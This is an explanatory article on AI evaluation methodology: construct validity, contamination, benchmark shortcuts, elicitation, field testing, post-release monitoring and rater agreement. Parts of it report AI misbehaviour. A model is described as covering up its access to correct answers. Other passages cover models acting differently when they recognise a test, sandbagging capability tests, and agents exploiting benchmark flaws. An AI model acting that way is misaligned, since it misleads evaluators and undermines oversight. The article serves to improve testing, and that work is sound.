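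squared loading of test 1 = (r₁₂ × r₁₃) / r₂₃

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between tests 1 and 2, and so on. If r₁₂ = 0.72, r₁₃ = 0.63 and r₂₃ = 0.56, the squared loading of test 1 is 0.81, which means the shared ability accounts for 81% of the differences between models on that test. This figure depends on some strong assumptions, although it looks like a validity score.

One assumption of the formula is that the tests' errors are unrelated. Suppose tests 1 and 2 use the same lenient grader, or both leaked into the same training data, and this raises their correlation to 0.80. The formula now gives 0.90, so the shared flaw has made one of the tests look more valid.

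The calculation also treats the models as independent. Thirty models from five developers share a lot of training data and methods, so they provide less information than 30 unrelated models would, just as several questions about one patient provide less information than questions about different patients.

The hardest problem is identifying the ability that the tests share. Larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so three medical tests may simply share a dependence on general capability. Researchers can try to adjust for this. If two medical tests correlate at 0.85 and each correlates at 0.90 with a general score, the correlation that remains after allowing for general capability is (0.85 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or 0.21. This could mean that the tests measure hardly anything specifically medical. It could also mean that medical skill consists largely of general capability, in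 which case the adjustment has removed most of what the tests were meant to measure. Deciding between these explanations requires a theory of what medical skill is.

These methods seem most useful for finding faults. A test has a problem if it doesn't correlate with others that are supposed to measure similar things, but correlating with all of them doesn't prove that it measures what its name suggests.

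### What 445 benchmark papers did

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark developers argue that their benchmarks are valid. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from recent years and none later than 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a small language model then removed off-topic papers, leaving 522. From these, a team of 29 experts selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

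For each paper, one expert answered a fixed set of questions about the phenomenon (their word for the construct), the task, the scoring and the claims. A second reviewer sorted the answers into categories, and the first expert then checked the sorting.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
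| Draws at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Takes tasks only from datasets that were easy to get | 12.3% |
| Scores at least partly by exact match with a set answer | 81.3% |
| Reports uncertainty or uses a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Gives evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |

More than a fifth of the papers never define what they measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions in the other papers to be contested, and "harmlessness" is a typical example. About 41% of all the papers therefore have a definition that most people in the field would accept.

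The percentages are themselves measurements made by experts. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On a yes-or-no question, that means agreeing about 76% of the time. Readers can easily differ on whether a definition is "contested", so the 47.8% is less reliable than it looks. The low figure for statistical tests is probably more reliable, because a paper either reports them or doesn't. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences, including some of the most influential ones.

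From these findings the researchers drew eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon precisely, and state what the definition leaves out.
2. Measure only that phenomenon. If answers must follow a strict format, test the model's formatting separately.
3. Pick tasks that represent the whole range, preferably by random or stratified sampling.
4. When reusing an older dataset, explain what changed and compare scores on the two versions.
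5. Prepare for contamination, for example by holding some questions back.
6. Justify the sample size and report uncertainty, including real disagreement among human raters.
7. Study the errors, to see whether the model failed for lack of the skill or for some other reason.
8. Explain why these tasks and this scoring fit the definition.

They apply the list to GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, and conclude that it is generally valid as a measure of grade-school maths. They are less convinced that a GSM8K score is evidence of "logical reasoning", which is a broader claim based on the same test.

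The recommendations are sensible, but they come from reading and discussing papers. Bean and colleagues did not test whether benchmarks that follow the recommendations predict anything better than benchmarks that ignore them. The care shown in a paper may also not match the quality of its test.

### Wrong answer keys

If a share e of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong, a model that answers a share p of the questions correctly will score about p × (1 − e), assuming its mistakes rarely match the key's. With 10% of the key wrong, a perfect model scores 90%. A model that is right 98% of the time scores about 88%, and most of its recorded failures are correct answers marked wrong. Errors in the key therefore matter most for the best models. A score well above the 90% ceiling, such as 97%, is also a warning sign, because the model must be reproducing many of the key's wrong answers, which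 it probably saw in training.

Wrong answer keys were among the reasons that Rabanser and colleagues dropped nearly half of τ-bench's airline tasks.

For programming tasks, the answer key is usually a set of automatic checks that the finished code must pass. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, discuss SWE-bench Verified, in which AI agents fix real software faults and people have vetted the checks by hand. Earlier research had found that agents could pass 5.2% of its tasks without a correct fix. Zhu and colleagues report that insufficient checks left 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. Strong models have such similar scores that even a small error in the answer key can change their ranking. Vetting can miss this kind of error, because an expert can confirm that every existing check is right without noticing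 that others are missing.

To correct errors in an answer key, experts usually answer the questions without seeing it, then resolve any differences between their answers and the key. To save time, they can start with questions where several strong models give the same answer but the key gives a different one. This finds many errors quickly but misses any that the models share with the key, so the experts should also check a random sample. If they check 50 random questions and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

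### Contamination

Test questions that leak into training data raise scores. Bean and colleagues expect this contamination even when developers act in good faith, because training data include so much of the internet. They also say that when a whole field spends years trying to improve on one benchmark, it keeps the methods that happen to suit that benchmark, and scores rise faster than the skill it is meant to measure.

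The most direct check is to write new questions to the same specification. When researchers did this for GSM8K, scores dropped significantly, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. However, a drop can also occur by chance or because the new questions are harder. If the medical model scored 80% on the original 200 questions and 71% on 100 new ones, the standard error of the 9-point drop would be about 5.4 points, so chance could explain it. Using more new questions would reduce that error. To check for a difference in difficulty, evaluators can give both sets to a model whose training ended before the original questions were published. If its score also falls by 9 points, the new set is harder.

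Benchmark authors can also add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the questions and filter them out of training data. This works only if developers do the filtering and nobody copies the questions elsewhere without the string. Some developers now report on contamination themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of that model, has a section on contamination that covers the SWE-bench tests and two tests involving images.

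In July 2026 NIST began a programme that keeps test questions from developers. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, researchers and other experts can contribute original datasets to the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), and developers can volunteer models for testing on them. All models are tested on the same data and scored the same way. The programme starts with models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases. NIST cautions that there are few datasets so far, and warns against assuming that the results predict performance across all real uses.

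Blind data are probably the best protection against contamination, but they do little to establish other aspects of a test's validity. A secret test can still have the wrong content or a faulty key, and secrecy makes both harder for outsiders to spot. Other researchers were able to find the errors in τ-bench because it was public. An organisation that keeps its questions secret should therefore have independent experts audit them in confidence. It should also limit how often a developer can submit, because a developer who tries hundreds of versions of a model can learn something about the questions even from total scores.

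### Passing without the skill

An agent that does nothing can pass 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket the airline doesn't allow anyone to change, and the right response is to leave the booking alone. Zhu and colleagues built an agent that returned empty responses, and the test counted it as successful on those tasks. It scored higher than an agent based on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, which passed about 35%.

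They set two conditions for a sound test of agents. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill in question. Outcome validity means that the test records a success if and only if the agent solved the task. As each "if and only if" can fail in two directions, there are four kinds of error:

| | Score too high | Score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity fails | An agent without the skill finds a shortcut (the empty responses on τ-bench) | A capable agent can't finish (websites in WebArena, a test of web browsing, limited how often agents could use them) |
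| Outcome validity fails | The test accepts bad work (KernelBench, a programming test, overstated correct code by 31 percentage points) | The test rejects good work (rigid assumptions about answer format lowered scores by 5.3% in an earlier study) |

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. They found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, which consists of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them. The researchers chose well-known benchmarks, so the proportions may not hold for others, but developers cite well-known benchmarks the most.

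Much of the checklist is ordinary engineering. Evaluators should wipe the test environment between tasks, keep the answers where the agent can't reach them, and freeze any websites or software the tasks depend on. KernelBench left correct answers in the computer's memory, where an agent's program could read them. The checklist also recommends writing an automatic solver to prove each task is possible, and investigating odd patterns in pilot runs. If an agent fails only the easy tasks, some of them may be impossible. It may have found a shortcut if it passes only the hard ones.

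An easy extra check is to run a few agents that plainly lack the skill, such as one that does nothing, one that guesses at random, and one that lists every possible answer. Whatever they score is the floor for that test, so a score of 45% is poor if the floor is 38%.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws. This reduced the benchmark's overestimate of performance by 33 percentage points, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the result. The reduction is stronger evidence than a count of failed checklist items because it shows that following the checklist can change a score by a large amount.

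Designing tests without shortcuts gets harder as agents improve, because a more capable agent can find shortcuts the designers never thought of. Checking only the final output won't reveal them. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a case where the model covered up its access to the correct answer. An evaluator who saw only the answer would have marked it right. Evaluators therefore need to read transcripts, or have a second model search them for signs of cheating and then check a sample of its verdicts by hand.

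In *How to Create a Benchmark*, Steunebrink (2026) cites audits that still find frequent validity flaws in widely used agent benchmarks, including incomplete checks and test software that agents can exploit. Steunebrink recommends that experts in the field write or specify the tasks, and that the tasks be about as hard as the best current models can manage. Hard tasks separate strong models well, but a test made up only of hard tasks does not represent the whole job, so its score does not estimate how often a model would succeed at that job.

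### Too little elicitation, or too much

A low score shows that a model lacks a skill only if the evaluators gave the model a fair chance to use the skill. Bean and colleagues describe a study in which the highest scores came from responses that the model rarely produced. The model could do the tasks but usually didn't, so a single trial would most likely have missed the ability.

The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists several less obvious causes of low scores. The model may be set to low reasoning effort. The company that hosts it may have compressed it to save money, or limited how much text it can take in. Its safeguards may be making it refuse. The guide suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap.

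Elicitation can also push a score too high. Suppose the health service tries 20 equally good instructions on its 200 questions, with one trial each, and reports the best result. Given the within-item variance of 0.06 from earlier, luck alone would make that result about 3 points too high.

To prevent this, the network recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring how the model behaves, roughly 70–80% for tuning the instructions and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. The network calls tuning on the final questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

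This protection makes the score from a small test much less precise. If the health service kept 50 of its 200 questions for the final score, it would avoid a bias of about 3 points, but the standard error would double from 2.8 to 5.7 points. The network says that its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more, so the service might do better to tune on 30 questions and keep 170 for the final score. A service that has already settled on its app's instructions has nothing to tune and can use all 200.

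### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when something in its input suggests a test, such as artificial names, an oddly convenient temptation or a familiar question format. This matters most for tests of behaviour, because a model that recognises a safety test may follow rules it would otherwise break, while one that recognises a maths exam still has to do the maths. Capability tests have the opposite problem, known as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Mythos Preview's results on dangerous capabilities.

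Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes includes remarks that the model may be in a test. The network tells evaluators to report such remarks with the results and to discuss how they might affect validity. It also warns that a model can recognise a test without writing such a remark, and that measuring this unstated recognition is an open research problem.

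A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so evaluators can run the same tasks in an obviously artificial version and a realistic one, and compare the model's behaviour. A large difference shows that the artificial version is a poor guide to behaviour in realistic settings, but a small difference is less informative because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can look for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to measure this unspoken recognition directly, and also suppressed the internal patterns it associated with recognising a test. If a model behaves worse when those patterns are suppressed, its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. That inference holds only if the researchers have identified the right patterns and suppressing them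 changes nothing else. Outside evaluators usually can't run this check, so they depend on what the developer chooses to do and report.

### What evaluators should document

Readers can examine a validity argument only if they know what the evaluators did. Two official documents address this for automated tests. NIST released the draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 for technical staff who evaluate language models and for people who read their reports, such as procurement officers. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The International Network's guide for third-party evaluators builds on that draft. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide as the network's first best-practice guidance.

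The network's guide asks evaluators to record:

- **The link to the construct:** what each benchmark claims to measure, how well the evidence supports that claim, and whether the benchmark measures the construct directly, relates to it in theory or predicts an outcome.
- **Every change to the protocol:** what the evaluators changed, why, and what happened to the results, including settings that they tried and dropped.
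- **How the model ran:** its version, the company hosting it, its reasoning effort and sampling settings, whether its safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them.
- **The scoring:** the metric, how the evaluators combined repeated trials, and full logs of both the model and any AI grader.
- **Problems:** bugs and what the evaluators did about them, and any remarks by the model about being in a test.

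The first item helps most with construct validity. The network takes much of its advice on constructs almost word for word from the checklist by Bean and colleagues, so the two sources don't count as independent endorsements of the same practices. In its glossary, the network describes preregistration as best practice. Evaluators who preregister write down and approve their experiments, and even draft the report, before they start work with the model. This suits Cronbach and Meehl's approach, because a prediction tests a theory much better when researchers make it before seeing the data.

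AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. The network's guide was still citing the initial version in July, and a list of announcements from NIST's AI centre in early December shows no final version. The list is only weak evidence, because it also omits the January notice of the draft. The centre has meanwhile turned to tests of uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift until 22 February 2027.

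## Will the result hold where the system is used?

Even a valid test only measures performance under its own conditions. Suppose the health service's 200 questions cover medical advice well, and doctors have checked both the marking notes and the AI grader. The 80% score then shows how well the model answers questions written by doctors and asked one at a time, but the service needs to predict what will happen when patients use the app.

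### Comparing the test with the app

Evaluators can start by listing how the test differs from the setting where people will use the system. NIST (2025) defines that setting, or context, as a combination of users, goals, tasks, resources and environments. For the health service, a comparison along five dimensions might look like this:

| Dimension | In the test | In the app | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
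| Users | Doctors, who know which symptoms matter | Patients, who may leave out the important one | Worse results |
| Tasks | 20% emergencies | 2% emergencies, plus questions about forms and appointments | Could go either way |
| Tools | The model works from memory | The model can look up the service's own guidance | Probably better results |
| Length of interaction | One question and one answer | A conversation | Better if the model asks good questions, worse if it loses track |
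| Stakes and error costs | Every failure costs one mark | A few failures could cost a life | None on the score, but large on the decision |

Evaluators can check the doubtful rows by changing only one condition. For example, they could ask patients to reword 50 of the doctors' questions and see whether the model's score on those 50 falls.

The seriousness of errors needs a separate calculation. The model in the example gives acceptable answers to 50% of emergencies and 87.5% of routine questions. Suppose a second model does so for 90% of emergencies and 80% of routine questions. In 1,000 real messages, 20 of them emergencies, the original model would fail about 10 emergencies and 122 routine messages, and the second would fail 2 and 196. The original gives more acceptable answers overall (87% against 80%). But the second model is the better choice if a missed emergency is more than about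 nine times as bad as a poor routine answer, because it avoids 8 missed emergencies and adds 74 routine failures. The service's board only has to agree on whether the ratio is above or below nine. A full calculation would also count the people each model sends to hospital needlessly.

### A trial with members of the public

Researchers led by the University of Oxford directly tested how much the users matter. According to Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, 1,298 people in the UK took part. The researchers and a group of doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, which Reuters (2026) describes as ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. Participants had to identify the likely condition and choose what to do, such as seeing a GP or calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned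 them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, as a control group, their usual resources, such as search engines.

On their own, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and recommended a correct action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose a correct action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group on either measure.

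The control group makes the trial much more informative because it shows that the models gave people no measurable advantage over the resources they already had. Comparing people who used a model with the model alone shows only that something went wrong when people used it.

The models' high score for identifying conditions was also a poor guide to the quality of their advice, even before any users were involved. If every participant had given the model all the details and followed its recommendation exactly, about 44% of the actions would still have been wrong.

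The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. Participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* adds that slight changes in a question could produce very different answers, and that participants struggled to separate good advice from bad when a reply contained both. A test that used complete, well-written questions and had a doctor read the replies would miss most of these problems.

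The trial is limited because its participants acted out written scenarios. People with real symptoms might describe them better because they can feel them, or worse because they are frightened. The main comparison supports only the claim that the models did not help people more than their usual methods did. This is weaker than the warning from one of the study's doctors that asking a language model about symptoms can be dangerous. All three models are also well behind current ones.

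### What newer models have done since

Models from early 2026 judge fairly well how urgently a patient needs care when researchers test them alone. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave six models 60 written cases in four formats. Average accuracy ranged from 78.7% to 84.4%, depending on the format. These figures are well above the 56.3% in the Oxford trial, but the cases were different, and for some cases the marking accepted either of two neighbouring answers.

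Their main interest was in an earlier study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, which had reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. That figure represents 33 of 64 answers, and the 64 answers concern only four cases, each in 16 variants. The original prompt made the model choose one of four letters and told it not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the basic version of each of those four cases on their six models:

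| Format | Share of emergency answers scored as not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt | 17% |
| Patient-style message, answer in the model's own words | 50% |
| Patient-style message, answer as a single letter | 21% |

The more natural format scored much worse, but all of its recorded failures were advice to get care the same day. The scoring counted this as "within 24–48 hours" because the only more urgent option was to go to the emergency department immediately. Also, 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient should check or report back, and a single-message test can't measure what would have happened next.

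Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and their study had no lay users, so it is still unclear whether people get more help from newer models than the Oxford participants got from GPT-4o. A health service that wants to know would have to run a trial like the Oxford one with its own app.

### Code that passes its tests

In programming, the gap between test and use can come from different standards of success. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults that AI agents try to fix. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) Four maintainers of three of the software projects in the set reviewed 296 AI-written fixes. They did not know whether a person or an AI agent had written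 each fix.

They also reviewed 47 fixes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and this time accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to allow for this inconsistency, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After the adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their scores from the automatic checks, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

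About half of the fixes that passed the automatic checks would not have been good enough for the maintainers. Some did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which automatic checks rarely cover.

METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt each, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after feedback, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated tools. METR found weak evidence that the acceptance rate was improving more slowly than the benchmark score, but the evidence mostly disappeared when METR looked only at models that were the best available when they were released.

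The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR notes that later models might perform differently. The 24-point gap is therefore out of date as an estimate for current models. But what automatic checks test will still differ from what maintainers want unless someone changes the checks.

### Human baselines and their faults

METR's 68% is a human baseline, the result that people get on the same task or under the same grading. Baselines have errors too, but without this one, readers might have blamed the AI agents for rejections that human work would also have received.

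One problem is sampling error. The 68% acceptance rate for human fixes is based on only 47 fixes, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%. A model with 34% of its fixes accepted could therefore have an adjusted score from 42% to 62%, even if the 34% were exact. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

People and models may also work under different conditions. The human programmers could revise their fixes after feedback, and a maintainer might have recognised a fix that the project had already accepted. The adjustment assumes that reviewers are equally likely to reject good work from people and from AI, which may not hold if human and AI work differ in style.

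The health service would also have to decide whom to compare the model with. If patients would otherwise search the web, the Oxford control group is a good example to follow, and experienced doctors would be too strict a baseline. If the app will replace a nurse on a telephone line, the nurse is the right comparison, and beating a search engine would prove little. In either case, the comparison group should have the information and time they would have in practice, and the graders should not know whose answers they are marking.

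### Field testing with users

In a field test, evaluators watch people use the system under partly controlled conditions. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that contamination is less likely in field tests than in benchmarking, because nobody can anticipate what thousands of testers will type.

NIST tried field testing in the pilot of its ARIA programme, described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). Five organisations submitted seven applications, which planned meals, planned trips or gave information about TV series without spoilers. NIST tested them at three levels. In model testing, an engineer typically ran a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it as they might in ordinary life. Annotators then labelled the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers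 filled in questionnaires.

Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, give results for three of the applications, using data from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. The scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean a greater risk that the application does not work as intended:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
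| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The TV guide looked better with the fixed prompts than in field testing, while the meal planner looked much worse. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the meal planner's result. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may handle single scripted prompts poorly, or the prompts may not resemble how people really plan meals.

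NIST's detailed scores suggest that users' failure to notice problems is not the main explanation. Annotators answered five questions about both the scripted and the field conversations. For the meal planner, the average across these questions fell from 6.30 in the scripted conversations to 2.84 in the field conversations, so the annotators also saw far fewer problems in the field.

The pilot was mainly a trial of the method. NIST took the highest of the three scores as each application's overall result, so the meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from a scripted test with eight prompts. The results have no error bars, and Greenberg and colleagues warn against using them to rank models. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme is not designed for certification or oversight. A field test with 19 people is too small to detect rare dangers. If each person had one conversation and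 none got a dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as 15%, at the 95% confidence level.

### Monitoring after release

Volunteers in a field test know they are in a study, and the evaluators usually set the task. To find out about ordinary use, an organisation has to monitor the system after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-4) draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. It divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. For the health service, functionality would include whether the advice is still sound, and human factors would include whether patients understand it.

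AI 800-4 mostly lists unsolved problems. Organisations lack agreed methods, monitoring can conflict with privacy, and companies have little incentive to share incident reports. In many cases the correct answer, against which the system's output could be checked, is unavailable or arrives late. The health service might learn weeks afterwards, or never, that a patient's chest pain was a heart attack.

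User feedback is easier to collect but often misleading. A workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that most people ignore pop-up surveys, and that those who answer tend to be unhappy. Suppose 10% of 10,000 conversations leave patients dissatisfied, and 20% of the dissatisfied patients respond but only 2% of the others do. The service would get 200 complaints and 180 favourable replies, so 53% of the feedback would be negative. The survey would also miss a more serious problem, because a patient falsely reassured about a heart attack may well be satisfied at the time.

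A better method is to have doctors review a random sample of conversations, with patients' consent and their identities removed. The service can then compare the failures with what its test predicted. After the results were reweighted to match the real share of emergencies, the test predicted that 87% of answers would be acceptable. Suppose doctors review 400 conversations and find 312 acceptable, or 78%. The standard error of the 9-point difference is about 3.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

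The types of failure are more informative than the total. The test predicted about 53 failures in 400 conversations, and the doctors found 88. Suppose that in 30 of the 88, the patient left out an important symptom and the model did not ask about it. This was unlikely to happen in the test, because doctors had written complete questions. The other 58 failures are close to the prediction, which suggests that the test was accurate for the situations it covered but did not cover patients leaving out important symptoms.

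A random sample of 400 conversations would include only about eight emergencies, far too few to check the predicted 50% success rate. The service would need to search for possible emergencies and review those separately. It should also sample some of the conversations the search did not flag, since the search might also miss emergencies that the model failed to recognise.

### Building an evaluation around the decision

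NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announces AI 200-2, a draft method for combining such tests. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST published the draft in August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. An organisation starts from its own objectives and puts together "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure. The health service could combine its 200 questions, a trial with patients and a review of real conversations.

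*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the draft's four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". Marks, a risk consultant, welcomes the draft's lack of a standard list of tests. The draft warns about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people treat it as a target.

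This flexibility is probably necessary, since a meal planner and a medical adviser need different tests. But it also allows an organisation to leave out the test its system is most likely to do badly on. Marks suggests that anyone relying on the results should ask what the organisation did not test. The health service can answer this from the table of differences between test and app, because any row without evidence shows a difference it has not tested.

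### Whose knowledge counts

A difference can go in the table only if somebody notices it, and people in different positions notice different things. In the ARIA pilot, annotators saw only slightly more risk in the TV guide's field conversations than in its scripted ones, with an average of 2.88 for the field and 2.29 for the scripted conversations on the five shared questions. The field testers' ratings came to 5.00, because they found the guide unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying. For the meal planner, the annotators rated the field conversations worse overall than the users did, at 3.56 against 2.03. With so few testers, these numbers are only illustrative, but neither group's ratings could have replaced the other's.

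The people who operate a system may know things that other experts don't. The maintainers in METR's study objected to working code because they would have had to look after it. In the health service, a receptionist might know that many messages come from people writing on behalf of an elderly parent, which the doctors who wrote the questions may not have considered.

Civil-society groups have pressed NIST to give more weight to the people AI systems affect. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), signed by 17 other organisations, responds to the draft of AI 800-2. The Alliance had used the draft to test whether language models steered home buyers towards different areas according to their race. It found that the most important decisions were the initial ones about what to measure. When it checked the raw data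 manually, it also found invented information and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed.

The signatories want evaluations in areas such as housing, employment and healthcare to test explicitly for discrimination and to combine benchmarks with human review, red teaming, field testing and monitoring. They also want legal and compliance staff to help design the tests.

Broad consultation is hard to turn into a measurement. A meeting with patients might produce 60 concerns, some of them about the health service rather than the model, and there is no obvious rule for weighing a common annoyance against a rare disaster. The items under MEASURE 4 in NIST's framework don't include one. The National Fair Housing Alliance accepts that the field has not yet translated the full range of human rights concerns and community impact into evaluation criteria. In the ARIA pilot, NIST waited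 until after testing to decide which questionnaire items would count towards the property it was measuring.

The reply is a much stronger objection to using consultation to produce a score than to using it to decide what to test. Suppose patients say that the app serves people with limited English badly. Evaluators could test this hypothesis with an ordinary paired comparison, writing 300 pairs of messages that describe the same symptoms, one in fluent English and one in a learner's English. If only the fluent version gets an acceptable answer in 33 pairs, and only the learner's version does in 9, the rate of acceptable answers is 8 percentage points higher for fluent English, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 12. Other concerns, such as whether people feel dismissed by a machine, may need interviews and may never be reducible to a single number.

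Whether a result holds in use also depends on who takes part in the test. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence opened the qualifying round of ARIA's red teaming to any adult living in the United States. Open enrolment brings in people an expert panel would leave out, but volunteers with time to attack a chatbot are not a representative sample of its users.

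Taking part can also be unpleasant for the people with the most relevant experience. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) studied people who tried to get discriminatory answers about their own group from language models. It measured their mood and distress before and after the work, because earlier studies had linked repeated exposure to such stereotypes with lower self-esteem. Organisations that ask affected people to find harmful outputs should plan for possible distress, for example by paying them properly and letting them stop at any time.

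## How consistent and accurate are expert judgements of AI systems?

Experts' judgements, like test scores, can vary from one occasion to the next or be wrong in the same direction every time. Comparing experts with each other helps measure the variation. Measuring their accuracy requires an independent record of the truth, which evaluators of AI systems seldom have, so most of the published evidence is about how much experts agree.

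Disagreement between experts limits how accurate they can be on average, although experts who agree can both be wrong. If every answer is either acceptable or not, and two doctors disagree on 20% of answers, one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so their error rates average at least 10%.

### Two experts, pass or fail

Suppose two doctors mark the same 100 answers from the health service's test:

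| | Second doctor passes | Second doctor fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First doctor passes** | 90 | 4 |
| **First doctor fails** | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 answers, so their percentage agreement is 92%. But each doctor passes 94% of the answers, and two people handing out passes at random at that rate would also agree most of the time. They would both pass 0.94 × 0.94, or 88.36%, and both fail 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.36%, which makes an expected agreement of 88.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap the doctors close:

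kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.920 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. These doctors disagree on 8% of answers, which is about 71% of the 11.3% expected by chance.

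Kappa is low here because failures are rare. If both doctors had passed 46 answers, both had failed another 46, and they had disagreed on the other 8, with each doctor passing 4 of them, they would still agree on 92%, but the agreement expected by chance would be 50% and kappa would be 0.84. Critics also object to how kappa models chance. According to *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, kappa is calculated as if raters always guess, so experts get no credit for passing nearly every answer when nearly every answer deserves to pass.

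The objection is fair, but the low kappa still points to a real problem. Suppose only 2 of the 100 answers are unacceptable, and each doctor judges 96% of answers correctly, with unrelated errors. On average, that produces almost exactly the table above. The same doctors would have a kappa of 0.85 on a test where half the answers were unacceptable, so 0.29 doesn't mean that they are bad judges. However, each marks about six of the 100 answers unacceptable, and about four of those six are fine. One doctor's marks would put the pass rate only 4 percentage points too low, but would be a poor guide to which answers are dangerous.

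Evaluators should therefore publish all four counts along with kappa. They should also report agreement on failures separately, calculated as twice the number of shared failures divided by the total number of fail marks the two doctors gave. Here that is 4 out of 12, or 33%, compared with 96% for passes. A confidence interval for kappa is just as important. Here the usual large-sample formula gives a wide interval, from about −0.07 to 0.65, because only ten answers got a fail mark from either doctor.

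Some researchers use Gwet's AC1 instead, which defines chance agreement differently and gives 0.91 for the same table. The choice can change how a result is described. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, two raters agreed on 91.2% of 1,170 decisions, with a kappa of 0.63 and an AC1 of 0.885. On a popular scale of verbal labels, the kappa counts as "substantial" agreement and the AC1 as "almost perfect". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) warns against applying those labels to AC1, since they were meant for kappa.

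### Scores and larger panels

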